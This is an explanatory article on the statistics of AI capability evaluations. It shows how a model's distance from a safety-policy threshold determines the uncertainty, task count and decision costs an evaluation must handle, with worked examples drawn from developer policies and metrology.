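# How distance from a decision threshold determines the precision an AI evaluation needs

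## Capability thresholds and the estimates compared with them

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as find a flaw in a piece of software, plan a laboratory procedure, or finish a day's programming work unaided. AI companies run these evaluations during a model's development and again before its release. Several companies have also published policies that require stronger safeguards for a model with certain dangerous abilities, or require its development to stop. A capability threshold is the level of a capability at which such a decision changes. To inform that decision, an evaluation must determine which side of the threshold the model is on. The precision this requires depends on how far the model is from the threshold.

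The simplest evaluation result is a success rate, the share of a set of tasks that the model solves. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. To calculate it, evaluators time or estimate how long experts need for tasks of very different lengths, fit a curve relating the model's success to task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, publishes time horizons regularly. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

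When no set of tasks can answer a question, the result is an expert judgement, as in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). After seeing non-public data, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. That second judgement has wide uncertainty, though nobody has quantified it.

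### Why developers tie decisions to thresholds

While a model is too weak to do serious harm, its limitations serve as the safeguard. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Once a model becomes capable enough to do serious harm, the company needs other safeguards, which cost money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A threshold marks the level of capability at which the company expects to start paying for such safeguards. Setting it early gives the company time to build them and lets outsiders tell when the company ought to act.

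Capability thresholds are now common in AI companies' safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers a dozen companies and lists eight whose policies include conditions for halting development. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this kind have since been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

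Capability thresholds vary in form. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) still treated it as the latest version in November. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if Anthropic's models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Less depends on this threshold than in 2023. Anthropic now presents the strictest mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, while its plans for itself are security projects, close logging of its own AI development, and risk reports that outsiders review.

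Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified safeguards adequate to that level. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 but still applied this threshold on 1 September.

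Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets its thresholds at "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without additional mitigations. The company applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added another type of level, "tracked capability levels", in certain domains.

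These thresholds are not test scores, so somebody has to decide what score corresponds to each one before evaluators can compare a result with it. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will be decisive. We assume for now that somebody has chosen the scores well.

### Twelve tasks out of forty

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can solve half of a certain class of hacking tasks, so the threshold is 50%. The developer draws 40 tasks from the class and tests a model on them, and the model solves 12.

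The estimate, which is the capability value the evaluation returns, is 30%. The margin is the distance between the estimate and the threshold on the same scale, here 20 percentage points. Another draw of 40 tasks might have given 10 successes or 15. This variation from run to run or task to task is random error, and it shrinks as the developer samples more runs or tasks. The standard uncertainty, u, is the standard deviation that expresses how far the true value may lie from the estimate. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, the part of u that comes from random error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.3 × 0.7/40), or about 7.2 points. Dividing the margin by u gives the standardised margin, z, of about 2.8.

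A confidence interval expresses u as a range. If the developer repeated the whole test many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. A common approximation is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times u, which here gives an interval from 16% to 44% that does not include the threshold.

Systematic error shifts every run in the same direction, so more runs do not reduce it. A frequent source is poor elicitation, which means that the prompting, tools, training and effort used in the test fail to bring out what the model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged on its policy page that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low (Anthropic, 2026). In the invented test, if the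 model failed ten tasks because it lacked a tool, a proper test would have shown 22 successes, or 55%, and put the model over the threshold. Running 4,000 tasks without the tool would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong figure, 30%. The 7.2 points above do not account for this kind of error, so they are a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

If the model solves 18 tasks instead of 12, the estimate is 45% and u is 7.9 points, hardly different from before. But the margin falls to 5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 60%. A model whose true success rate was exactly 50% would solve 12 or fewer of 40 tasks less than 1% of the time, and 18 or fewer about 32% of the time. With nearly the same precision, the test gives a clear result at 12 tasks solved but a borderline one at 18, where the true rate could plausibly be on either side of the threshold.

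### How much precision is enough

When a decision depends on a single threshold, an evaluation is precise enough if it establishes which side of the threshold the model is on. The acceptable uncertainty depends on how far the model is from the threshold and on the chance of error the decision-maker will tolerate.

In symbols, the evaluation needs z ≥ k, where k depends on the tolerated chance of error, and so

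u ≤ margin / k.

If errors are normally distributed and only errors in one direction matter, k is about 1.64 for a tolerated 5% chance of a wrong conclusion and 2.33 for 1%. The values below are the largest standard uncertainties, in percentage points, that still let us conclude which side of the threshold the true value is on.

| Margin | Largest u at 5% | Largest u at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.2 | 8.6 |
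| 10 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The 40-task test, with a u between 7 and 8 points, is good enough for the top row and for no other. (How many tasks each row would take is a separate calculation, and the number grows faster than the table suggests.)

The tolerated chance means that a model exactly at the threshold would score this far below it in at most 5% of tests. The probability that this particular model has crossed the threshold is different, because it also depends on what the evaluators had reason to believe before the test. Evaluators don't know the margin before testing, so they have to guess it from earlier models or a rough first test and revise the guess as results come in.

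Higher stakes call for more precision, but they affect it through k, which rises slowly as the tolerated chance of error falls. Cutting that chance from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of fifty, raises k from 1.64 to 3.09, so u has to shrink by a little less than half. Reducing the margin from 20 points to 5 means that u has to shrink to a quarter of its size. A threshold for help with biological weapons has about the highest stakes of any, but a rough test can still place a weak model below it if the model fails nearly everything. High stakes are a good reason to look harder for systematic errors in that test, and adding tasks is no substitute for doing so.

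More precision is not always better. If the developer in the example ran 4,000 tasks and again found 30%, u would drop to 0.7 points and the decision would stay the same. The developer would probably have gained more by checking whether the model had the right tools. Someone tracking progress from one model to the next, rather than making this decision, may well want the more precise figure.

Real cases near a threshold are as hard to settle as the table suggests. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. After gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, it had concluded by 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did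 meet the threshold. Preliminary results were enough to justify precautions more than three weeks before OpenAI reached a firm conclusion.

Anthropic's doubling threshold is even harder to assess because the estimate nearly equals it. METR studied the company from inside. According to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, it found that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the twelve months before, on an internal index. Cotra concludes that the company has already crossed the threshold. But the policy asks for double the fastest extended rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research, over at least three model generations, as well as double the rate it would otherwise expect. The preceding twelve months may not match that baseline, and with an estimate of "about two" and a threshold of two, a modest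 difference in baseline could put the result on either side. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot easily narrow the uncertainty themselves.

Anthropic's own verdicts from the same week also differ. Zinner (2026) compares them in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 9 November the company judged, with stated uncertainty, that its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the first verdict is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

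### Where the idea comes from

Long before anyone tested language models, specialists in metrology, the science of measurement, recognized that the precision a measurement needs depends on its intended use. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology published the third edition of the field's standard dictionary, the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, in 2012. The dictionary defines measurement uncertainty as a parameter that describes the spread of values attributed to a quantity, based on the information used. A target measurement uncertainty is an upper limit on that spread, chosen according to the intended use of the results.

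Fitness for purpose is the broader notion, and the vocabulary has no entry under that name. Its closest term is validation, which means verifying that an item meets specified requirements that are adequate for an intended use. The phrase "fit for purpose" is common in analytical chemistry, where it describes data that let the user make technically correct decisions for a stated purpose.

Neither definition includes the margin, which becomes relevant when the intended use is a yes-or-no decision. If a bridge has a limit of 40 tonnes, a driver's guess that is good to within 5 tonnes is fit for purpose for a lorry of about 15 tonnes, but a lorry of about 39.5 tonnes needs a calibrated weighbridge. The use is the same for both lorries, but the target uncertainty differs because one is much closer to the limit. A laboratory with thousands of routine samples will often set one target for all of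 them because it cannot know in advance how close each will be to the limit. AI developers test far fewer models, at much greater cost per test, and can usually estimate from the previous model roughly how close the next one will be to a threshold, so setting the target case by case is more practical for them.

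## How the margin sets the number of test tasks needed

To turn a particular model's margin into a number of tasks, evaluators need to calculate the chance that the estimate and the true value lie on opposite sides of the threshold, then find the sample size that keeps this chance tolerably small.

### The chance of being on the wrong side

Suppose that the errors of a test follow a normal distribution with standard deviation u. Suppose also that the evaluators start from a flat prior, which means that before the test they consider every true value equally plausible. Once they have an estimate, their uncertainty about the true value is a normal curve centred on the estimate, again with standard deviation u. The threshold lies z standard deviations (the margin divided by u) from the centre of this curve. The chance that the true value lies beyond the threshold is therefore

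P(other side) = Φ(−z),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| z | Chance that the true value is on the other side |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

In the 40-task example with a threshold of 50%, the model that solved 12 tasks has a z of about 2.8. The formula gives a chance of about 0.3% that its true success rate is 50% or more. For the model that solved 18, z is 0.64 and the chance is 26%.

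A flat prior seldom matches what evaluators believe. Suppose earlier models led them to expect a true success rate of about 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the new model then solves 18 of 40 tasks, the chance that it has crossed the threshold is about 2%, compared with 26% under a flat prior. If they had expected 55%, with the same standard deviation, the chance would be 69%. A flat prior is still a sensible default for evaluators who want the conclusion to rest on the test alone. The choice of prior makes little difference with enough tasks, but it can change the conclusion when the result is borderline, so evaluators should state which prior they used.

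Quality engineers use the same formula. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) applies it to the approval of factory production processes, with the same stated assumption about the prior. "Capability" there means how well a process keeps its parts within specified limits, but as in an AI evaluation, someone estimates a number from a limited sample and compares it with a fixed threshold. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) treats z as a signal-to-noise ratio, with the margin as the signal and the uncertainty as the noise. Jiang and Yang also warn there that the normal formula can be inaccurate for small samples.

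### From a chance of error to a number of tasks

Suppose a model's true success rate p₁ is below the threshold p₀. The evaluators choose a cut-off score between the two. If the model scores below the cut-off, they clear it, meaning they judge it to be below the threshold.

They want to clear a model that is exactly at the threshold no more than 5% of the time, because that would be a missed crossing. This puts the cut-off 1.645 standard uncertainties below the threshold:

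cut-off = p₀ − 1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

They also want to clear a model at p₁ at least 95% of the time, because failing to clear it would be a false alarm. This puts the cut-off 1.645 standard uncertainties above p₁:

cut-off = p₁ + 1.645 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n).

Both conditions hold with the fewest tasks when the two expressions are equal. Solving for n gives

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.645 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

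The formula is standard. *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), derives it to test whether a factory's share of defective items has changed. In its example, a production line normally turns out 10% defective items, and the manager wants to notice a rise to 20%. The manager accepts a 5% risk of stopping the line needlessly and a 10% risk of missing the rise, so 1.282 replaces the second 1.645, and the required sample is about 102 items. Evaluators can also set different risks for the two errors, and often should, because a missed crossing may do far more harm than a false alarm.

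With a threshold of 50% and a 5% risk of either error, the formula gives these numbers, rounded up:

| True success rate | Margin in points | Tasks needed | Cut-off score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 11 | 25% |
| 30% | 20 | 63 | 40% |
| 40% | 10 | 266 | 45% |
| 45% | 5 | 1,077 | 47.5% |
| 49% | 1 | about 27,000 | 49.5% |

These requirements are stricter than the limits on u given earlier for the same margins. A standard uncertainty of 12.2 points, which about 17 tasks would achieve, is small enough to interpret an observed margin of 20 points. But when evaluators plan a test, they have to allow for the possibility that chance will bring the estimate closer to the threshold than the true value is. With 17 tasks, a model whose true rate was 30% would score low enough only roughly half the time, and raising that to 95% takes 63 tasks.

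The formula has the square of the margin in its denominator. For success rates between about 30% and 70%, the numerator stays near 2.7, so for a threshold of 50% the number of tasks needed is approximately 2.7 divided by the square of the margin, with the margin written as a fraction. Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks, and a margin one tenth as large needs a hundred times as many. This is because a smaller margin requires a proportionally smaller standard uncertainty, which is inversely proportional to the square root of n, the number of tasks.

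Specialised benchmarks have far fewer tasks than the lower rows of the table require. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists several whose tasks experts had to write or check by hand: FrontierMath has around 300 mathematics problems, SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, and MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions. If the tasks were independent, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified would be large enough for a margin of 10 points, but none of the three would be large enough for a margin of 5. CUAD, a set of 510 contracts with expert labels, cost an estimated $2 million, or about $3,900 a contract. At that price, 27,000 tasks would cost over $100 million.

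General advice on sample size can mislead here. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions, and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. The 969 figure depends on the choice of 3 points. For a decision about a threshold of 50%, 1,000 tasks are far more than necessary for a model at 10% and far too few for one at 49%. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends weighing the result of a power analysis against the evaluator's budget instead of using a fixed number. A power analysis calculates how likely a test is to detect a difference of a given size. The formula above is a power analysis in which that difference is the margin.

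### Small tests need exact calculations

The normal approximation is least accurate where the table lists the fewest tasks. With 11 tasks, the evaluators would clear a model that solved 2 or fewer. By the exact binomial distribution, they would wrongly clear a model at the threshold 3.3% of the time, which is acceptable, but they would fail to clear a model with a true rate of 10% in 9.0% of tests, nearly twice the risk they had agreed to. The smallest test that keeps both risks under 5% has 13 tasks and clears a model that solves 3 or fewer. The NIST handbook recommends correcting the sample size by adding one divided by the margin, which here gives 14 tasks, one more than needed.

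The same problem arises when interpreting a result. For the model that solved 12 of 40 tasks, the normal formula gave a 0.3% chance of a true rate of 50% or more. An exact calculation from the same flat prior gives 0.6%. The difference doesn't matter here, but an evaluator who needed to keep the chance below 0.5% would reach the wrong conclusion with the approximation. The approximation is least accurate in the tails, so the two methods agree to within a percentage point for the model that solved 18 tasks, whose score was closer to 50%.

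The approximation fails altogether when a model solves no tasks. The formula for u then gives zero, so z is infinite and the result looks certain after a single failed task. Bowyer and colleagues measured the effect of this and related faults. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates drawn evenly between 0% and 100%, and counted how often different intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, an adjusted formula that most statistical software includes, or a Bayesian interval with a flat prior. Both had close to the right coverage in small samples.

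The Clopper-Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution, guarantees at least the stated coverage but is often wider than necessary. The extra width may be acceptable for a safety decision. When a model fails all n tasks, the interval's 95% upper bound on the true success rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05, which is about 3/n for large n. Five failures in five tasks are enough to rule out a true rate of 50% with 95% confidence, since a model with that rate would fail all five only 3.1% of the time.

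A threshold close to zero requires far more test tasks. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the number for red-team tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output from a model. To keep the chance of seeing no harmful output below 5% when the true rate is 1%, evaluators need 299 independent prompts. If the rate that matters is 0.1%, they need 2,995, more than any of the eight public test suites in Kaur's comparison contains. AdvBench, a widely used suite of 520 prompts, would produce no harmful output in 59% of tests on a model with a true rate of 0.1%. The number of prompts needed here is inversely proportional to the threshold, not to its square, because random error also shrinks as the rate approaches zero. But a model can be at most 0.1 percentage points below a threshold of 0.1%, so even a model that never produces harmful output needs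 a long test.

### When the model is at the threshold

As the true success rate approaches the 50% threshold, the required number of tasks grows without limit, and at exactly 50% no number is enough. Under the simplest decision rule, evaluators clear any model that scores below 50%. With an odd number of tasks, which rules out a tie, a model whose true rate is exactly 50% has a one-half chance of being cleared, whether the evaluators run 11 tasks or 10,001. Extra tasks bring the score closer to 50%, but they don't make it more likely to fall on one side of the threshold than the other.

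| Tasks | Chance of clearing a model at 50% | At 49% | At 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 50% | 58% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 50% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 10,001 | 50% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, prove the general version for factory processes. Engineers measure the capability of such a process with an index, the distance from the process average to the nearer specification limit divided by three standard deviations of the output. Many manufacturers approve a process if its estimated index is at least 1.33. Under standard conditions, the chance of approval for a large sample is close to

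Φ(√n (C − C₀)/σ),

where C is the true index, C₀ the threshold and σ/√n the standard uncertainty of the estimate. This is the same function as before, with the true distance from the threshold in place of the observed one. It needs no prior, since it describes how the estimate varies around a fixed true value. When C equals C₀ the chance tends to one half as the sample grows. The range of true values around the threshold for which the decision remains unreliable does narrow, in proportion to 1/√n.

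The effect is large at sample sizes that engineers use. In the paper's simulations with 32 measured parts, a process whose true index was within about 0.05 of the threshold got the wrong verdict more than 30% of the time. Jiang and Yang also examined 880 real dimensions of manufactured parts, each measured 32 times. They drew 5,000 new samples from each set of measurements and counted how often the verdict changed. For the median dimension it never did, because most dimensions were far from the threshold. For about 8% of the dimensions, it changed in more than a fifth of the new samples. A sample of 32 was therefore ample for most of these decisions and too small only for the few dimensions near the threshold of 1.33.

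Evaluators therefore have to decide how close to the threshold they still need a reliable verdict. The range in which they would tolerate either verdict is called an indifference zone, and in the sample-size table it runs from p₁ to p₀. Evaluators who choose a zone from 40% to 50% need 266 tasks. They will then clear a model with a true rate at or below 40% at least 95% of the time, and one at or above 50% at most 5% of the time. They have no such assurance for a model inside the zone. The cut-off is 45%, so a model with that true rate has about an even chance of being cleared.

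Inspectors who accept or reject batches of goods have long planned this way. *Methods and formulas for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, documentation for the statistics program Minitab, describes how the program uses a defect rate that the buyer finds acceptable, a higher one that the buyer wants to reject, and a tolerated risk of error at each to calculate how many items to inspect and how many defects to allow. The gap between the two rates is called the indifference zone.

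Evaluators should fix the width of the zone before they see any results, because the required number of tasks depends on it. *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) defines the required sample as the smallest one that raises the chance of approval to a chosen reliability, such as 95%, for a process with a given true index. To get a number from that definition, someone must pick a true index some distance above the threshold. Choosing the width afterwards is also open to abuse, because evaluators can make almost any test look large enough by picking a suitable width. Kaur therefore asks evaluators to specify in advance the smallest effect they want to detect.

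A confidence interval cannot replace this choice. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) makes this point about choosing between two AI agents: an interval around a score does not determine which threshold matters, which errors are acceptable or how often the evaluator may decline to decide. The width of the zone should depend on the consequences. If a model that solves 45% of the hacking tasks is practically as dangerous as one that solves 50%, the developer loses little by treating it as though it had crossed the threshold, and a zone of 5 percentage points or more is reasonable.

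### Related tasks and repeated runs

All these numbers are correct only if the tasks are independent, and in practice they seldom are. A developer who needs 266 hacking tasks may write ten variants for each of 27 pieces of software. A model will tend to solve most of a program's variants or fail most of them, depending on whether it can figure out how the program works, so each further variant adds less information than a task about a new program would.

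Statisticians call such a group of related items a cluster, and they account for it with a clustered standard error. This adds to the ordinary squared standard error a term for every pair of tasks in the same cluster:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different tasks in one cluster, s̄ is the average score over all tasks, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If the scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller compared the two kinds of standard error on real results from Anthropic's models. On RACE-H, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered one was 1.10 times as large. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large, and on DROP, another reading test, 3.05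 times. Precision goes with the square of these ratios, so it took more than nine DROP questions to provide as much information as one independent question.

That calculation needs results, so for planning there is a simpler approximation, the design effect. If each cluster has m tasks and the correlation between two scores in the same cluster is ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and the effective number of tasks is n divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision. When clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the average size is a reasonable value for m. The standard uncertainty grows with the square root of the design effect.

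For a true rate of 40% and a threshold of 50%, the table gave 266 independent tasks. If the developer writes the tasks in families of ten, the requirement becomes:

| Correlation within a family | Design effect | Tasks needed | Families needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 266 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 506 | 51 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 985 | 99 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,660 | 266 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of tasks needed. A developer who ignored it and ran 266 tasks would have the equivalent of 140 independent tasks, enough for a margin of about 14 points but not for 10. Adding variants to a fixed number of families can't raise the effective number of tasks above the number of families divided by ρ. For twenty families with a correlation of 0.1, that limit is 200, so the test can't reach the 266 independent tasks that this row requires.

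Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters a test with a nominal 5% error rate errs 8% to 12% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem in their simulations of small clustered evaluations. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Kaur warns that putting the effective number of tasks into the exact binomial formula does not solve the problem, because that formula requires a whole number of independent trials.

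Running 40 tasks 25 times each is much cheaper than writing 1,000 tasks, but the 1,000 results also fall into clusters, one for each of the 40 tasks. Random error comes partly from which tasks the developer happened to draw and partly from the model's inconsistency on a given task, and repetition reduces only the second part. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks. A second run of every task cuts the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. In that case, 25 runs of 40 tasks give about the same precision as one run each of 111 independent tasks.

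The main analysis in *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individual people by name, covers 2,400 runs, 20 for each prompt. The correlation between runs of the same prompt was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9. The 2,400 runs therefore gave the same precision as 407 independent runs.

Whether the choice of tasks counts as a source of error depends on what the threshold refers to. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. If a developer defines its threshold as a score on one particular set of tasks, there is no sampling error from the choice of tasks, and repeated runs can make the result as precise as needed. In the hacking example, the threshold is half of a whole class of tasks. A real attacker would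 not restrict a model to the 40 tasks that the developer drew, so the developer needs to measure accuracy across the whole class and has to include the uncertainty from sampling tasks.

Published results don't always allow readers to make these corrections. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. If prompts are the independent units, the exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and did not report how many were harmful. Users receive individual responses, and readers cannot calculate the rate per response from the card. The unit matters even more when a human expert does the probing. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert, each adapted to the last answer, as a single trial. A second independent trial would require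 starting over with a different person or a new random seed.

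## What a wrong call near the threshold costs

The closer a model is to the threshold, the more tasks evaluators need to place it on the right side. An obvious objection is that the extra tasks aren't worth running, because a model that solves 51% of the hacking tasks is hardly more dangerous than one that solves 49%. A developer who mistakes one for the other should therefore lose little.

The objection is stronger if the developer set the threshold well, at the level where the harm that stronger safeguards prevent starts to outweigh their drawbacks. Near that level the two nearly balance, so a wrong call in either direction causes only a small loss. Whether the objection holds depends on how the loss from a wrong call changes with the model's true distance from the threshold.

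### Two shapes of loss

Suppose the estimate is below the threshold and the evaluators clear the model. If harm jumps at the threshold, a missed crossing costs a fixed amount C, whether the model is 1 point past the threshold or 20. The expected loss is C times the chance that the model has crossed. With normal errors and a flat prior, as before, this is

C·Φ(−z).

If harm instead grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold, at a cost of c per point, the expected loss is

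c·u[φ(z) − zΦ(−z)],

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. In words, the expected loss is the chance of a crossing, times the average distance past the threshold if there has been one, times the cost per point. With the estimate at the threshold, the chance is 50% and the average distance is 0.80u, which multiply to about 0.40u. At z = 2 the chance is 2.3% and the average distance 0.37u, which multiply to 0.0085u.

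| z | Expected loss if harm jumps | Expected loss if harm grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 C | 0.399 cu |
| 1 | 0.16 C | 0.083 cu |
| 2 | 0.023 C | 0.0085 cu |
| 3 | 0.0013 C | 0.0004 cu |

Under both shapes, a borderline result carries the largest expected loss. Evaluators know only that the estimate is close to the threshold, while the objection assumes that the model itself is. The model that solved 18 of 40 tasks had an estimate 5 points below the threshold and a 26% chance of having crossed it. If it has crossed, it is on average 4.8 points past the threshold. Counting the distance as zero if it hasn't crossed, the expected distance past the threshold is about 1.25 points. For the model that solved 12 tasks, it is less than 0.01 points.

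### What better information is worth

A better test is worth running only if it might change the decision. Evaluators should spend no more on it than the value of perfect information, which is the expected loss they would avoid by learning the true value. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to act on the estimate, and the value of perfect information equals the expected loss in the table. It therefore peaks at the threshold under both shapes.

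*The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) works through the proportional case with an oil well. A company expects the well to be worth $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, so its estimate is half a standard deviation from the break-even point. Perfect information is worth $3.96 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its result has a 0.5 correlation with the well's true value. For a company indifferent to risk, the survey is worth only about $0.8 million by Bickel's formula, much less than half the value of perfect information. If the well's expected value were zero, the same survey would be worth about $4 million, twice its price.

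The two shapes differ in how much precision is worth buying. When the estimate is at the threshold and harm jumps, perfect information is worth C/2 however small u already is. When harm grows in proportion, it is worth 0.4cu, so every gain in precision leaves less to gain. Suppose a first test puts the estimate exactly at the threshold and the evaluators then add more independent tasks. The larger test can be expected to capture these shares of the value of perfect information:

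| Total tasks, relative to the first test | If harm jumps | If harm grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 71% |
| 4 times | 67% | 87% |
| 16 times | 84% | 97% |
| 100 times | 94% | 99.5% |

With 40 tasks and an estimate of 50%, the standard error, u, is 7.9 points. If the harm from a wrong call grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, even perfect information is worth no more than avoiding the harm of being about 3.2 points on the wrong side. A test of 27,000 tasks would cost over $100 million at the price of expert-labelled contracts, so it would pay for itself only if each point past the threshold did more than $30 million of harm, as it might for some dangerous capabilities.

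The calculation can also start from a fixed true value. In *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, Manski and Tetenov (2020) argue for judging a decision rule by the chance of an error multiplied by the size of the loss. They consider a trial with about 100 patients in each group, in which 25% of patients on standard care die and clinicians adopt a new drug only if its benefit is statistically significant. Clinicians would wrongly reject a drug with 20% mortality in 86.8% of trials, and one with 15% mortality in 57.4%. Rejecting the 15% drug is the less frequent error but does more damage, with an average loss across all trials of 5.7 lives per 100 patients, compared with 4.3 for the 20% drug.

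If clinicians simply choose whichever treatment did better in the trial, the expected loss is greatest when the true gap is moderate, at 5.4 points, because errors are less harmful when the gap is smaller and rarer when it is larger. Suppose the hacking test has 40 tasks and evaluators clear every model that scores below 50%. The same calculation then shows that the expected loss is greatest for a model whose true rate is about 6 points past the threshold. By the normal approximation, evaluators would clear such a model in about 23% of tests, for an expected loss of 1.3 points of harm. About 70 tasks would reduce that to 1 point. So if harm really is proportional to the distance past the threshold, a test far too small to tell 49% from 50% can still keep the expected loss low.

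### When one error costs more than the other

For a dangerous capability, a missed crossing will usually cost more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Clearing the model has an expected loss of p times the cost of a missed crossing, and treating it as having crossed has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The two are equal at the break-even probability

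p* = (cost of false alarm) / (cost of false alarm + cost of missed crossing),

and evaluators should treat the threshold as crossed when p is higher than this. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) derives the same expression for any choice between acting and holding back when each kind of error has a fixed cost.

If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, evaluators should clear a model only if the probability that it has crossed the threshold is at most 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. With normal errors, its estimate must then be at least 1.64 standard uncertainties below the threshold, a margin called a guard band. The model that solved 12 tasks has about a 0.3% chance of having crossed, so it passes. The model that solved 18 is probably below the threshold too, but it needs the stronger safeguards because its estimate falls within the guard band.

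Unequal costs also change where information is most valuable. At p = 5%, requiring safeguards and not requiring them have the same expected loss, and perfect information is worth 95% of the cost of a false alarm. At p = 50%, the evaluators would require safeguards anyway, and perfect information is worth only 50% of that cost. A better test is therefore most valuable for results some way below the threshold, where the decision would flip.

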